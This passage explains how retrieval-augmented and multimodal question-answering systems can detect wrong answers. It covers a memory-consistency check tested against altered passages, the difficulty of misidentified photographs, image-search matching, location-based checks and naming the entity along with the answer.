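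Setiawan also tested a check that compares each answer with the model's answer from memory and declines to answer if the two disagree. This lowered the share of misleading questions the model answered to 13.3%, but also lost many correct answers. The check would help less with rare subjects, because it accepts the passage whenever the model has no confident answer of its own.

A misidentified photograph is in one respect harder to detect than Setiawan's altered passages. A fact-checker with a good encyclopedia could catch those passages because they were false. Checking the entry on the Forbidden City against other sources would only confirm it, since the entry is true but doesn't match the photograph. To find the error, the system has to check the entry against the photograph itself.

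A multimodal graph can store pictures of the Forbidden City to compare with the user's photograph. But CRAG-MM's image search found the right entity only about half the time, so a close match is weak evidence that the name is right when many things look alike. Other facts in the graph may be more useful. If a phone records that a butterfly photograph was taken in Brazil and the graph places the named species only in Europe, the name is probably wrong. This check fails when the actual species and the named one live in the same area, as many easily confused species do.

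The system can also state the name along with the fact. A visitor standing in Shenyang can more easily spot the mistake in "This is the Forbidden City, which is in Beijing" than in "Beijing" alone. But most people who need to ask what an obscure moth eats won't know whether the name is right.
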